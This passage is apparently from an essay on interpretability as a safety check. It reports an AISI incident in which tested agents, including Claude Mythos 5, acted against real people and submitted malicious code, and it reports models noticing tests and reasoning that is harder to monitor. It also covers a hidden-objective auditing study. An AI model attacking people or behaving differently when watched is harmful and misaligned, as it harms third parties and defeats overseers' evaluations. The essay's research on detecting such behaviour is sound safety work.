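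It isn't safe to rely on asking the model either. In July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One model, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI's researchers replayed the scenario, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often judged that such an attack would be harmful, so its stated judgement would not have predicted its conduct.

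Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. Measuring a model's awareness of testing from its internals, as was done with Sonnet 4.5, could help answer that.

### What researchers now expect

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set an ambitious target for the company to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He compared this to giving a model a brain scan. His main reason was that AI systems would soon be so powerful and autonomous that he thought it unacceptable for people not to understand how they work.

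Nanda, who had led the clock-addition study, was more doubtful the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that the tools leave out part of what a model computes, so researchers who find no sign of deception cannot rule it out. He did not think testing alone would be reliable either, and he wanted interpretability to be one of several imperfect safeguards. That is a sensible way to use a tool such as a deception probe that is usually right.

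Also in May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of effort had produced few practical results, and that a short account of the parts rarely explains complex systems such as minds and the weather. They preferred to start from large-scale patterns in a model's activity and work downwards. Their criticism is strongest against the hope of a full description. It applies less well to probes and steering, which already work with large-scale directions, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

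*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems, where it can measure progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named the Sonnet 4.5 work as one of the cases that had influenced his thinking.

Anthropic's team has made a similar move. Its main aim used to be a full understanding of neural networks, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that developers may soon learn less from reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than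 GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that real incidents have created demand for investigations into what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also wants to anticipate how training will shape later models, and comparing checkpoints might help with this.

These researchers disagree more about how reliable partial explanations can become than about whether they are useful. With 2027 only weeks away, probes and comparisons fall well short of Amodei's target, but they can already expose a misleading test score.

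### Whether automated explanation can keep up

People can't do all this reading by hand. Ge and colleagues' largest crosscoder had 98,304 features for one layer of a model with only 160 million weights. At five minutes per feature, a person would need 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time work, to go through them.

Language models already do much of the work of interpreting features. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 summarise features and rate their complexity. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Claude Opus 4.1 described each feature from the text that activated it most strongly, and the researchers then tested the relevant features by steering.

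Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe individual units and put the descriptions through several tests. In such tests, a second model sees only the description and must pick out texts that activate the unit, predict how strongly it will respond, or write a new text that activates it. A description that sounds plausible but is wrong should fail. One of the units they discuss usually responds to Colorado but in rare cases responds to tornadoes instead. A description that mentioned only Colorado would do well on most samples of text but would be wrong in those rare cases, which a safety investigator might need to know about.

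*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder, a system that learns to compress something and then rebuild it from the compressed version. Here the compressed version is ordinary writing about the model's activity, so researchers can score the writing by how accurately the activity can be rebuilt from it. They can do this without knowing the right explanation beforehand. But a person may still misunderstand writing that scores well, because the program that rebuilds the activity might rely on details of wording that mean nothing to a reader.

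Better models should speed up explanation as well as learning, so learning will not necessarily outpace explanation. Checking the explanations may be the slower part. In the 2025 trial with electrical circuits, language models gave high marks to some wrong explanations, and a model that explains its successor might share the successor's blind spots. The designer can also control the pace, for example by releasing a new checkpoint only after someone has compared it with the old one and tested the explanation of the differences. This would delay improvements, and it would not suit a system that has to learn from every conversation immediately.

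A good way to test the explainers is to plant a change and see whether they find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the aim. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not. Because the successful teams also had the training data, the result does not show how much interpretability contributed on its own. Researchers could run the same test on automated explainers with many planted changes, and count how often they find the change and how often they report one that isn't there. Those rates would apply only to the kinds of change that somebody had thought to plant.
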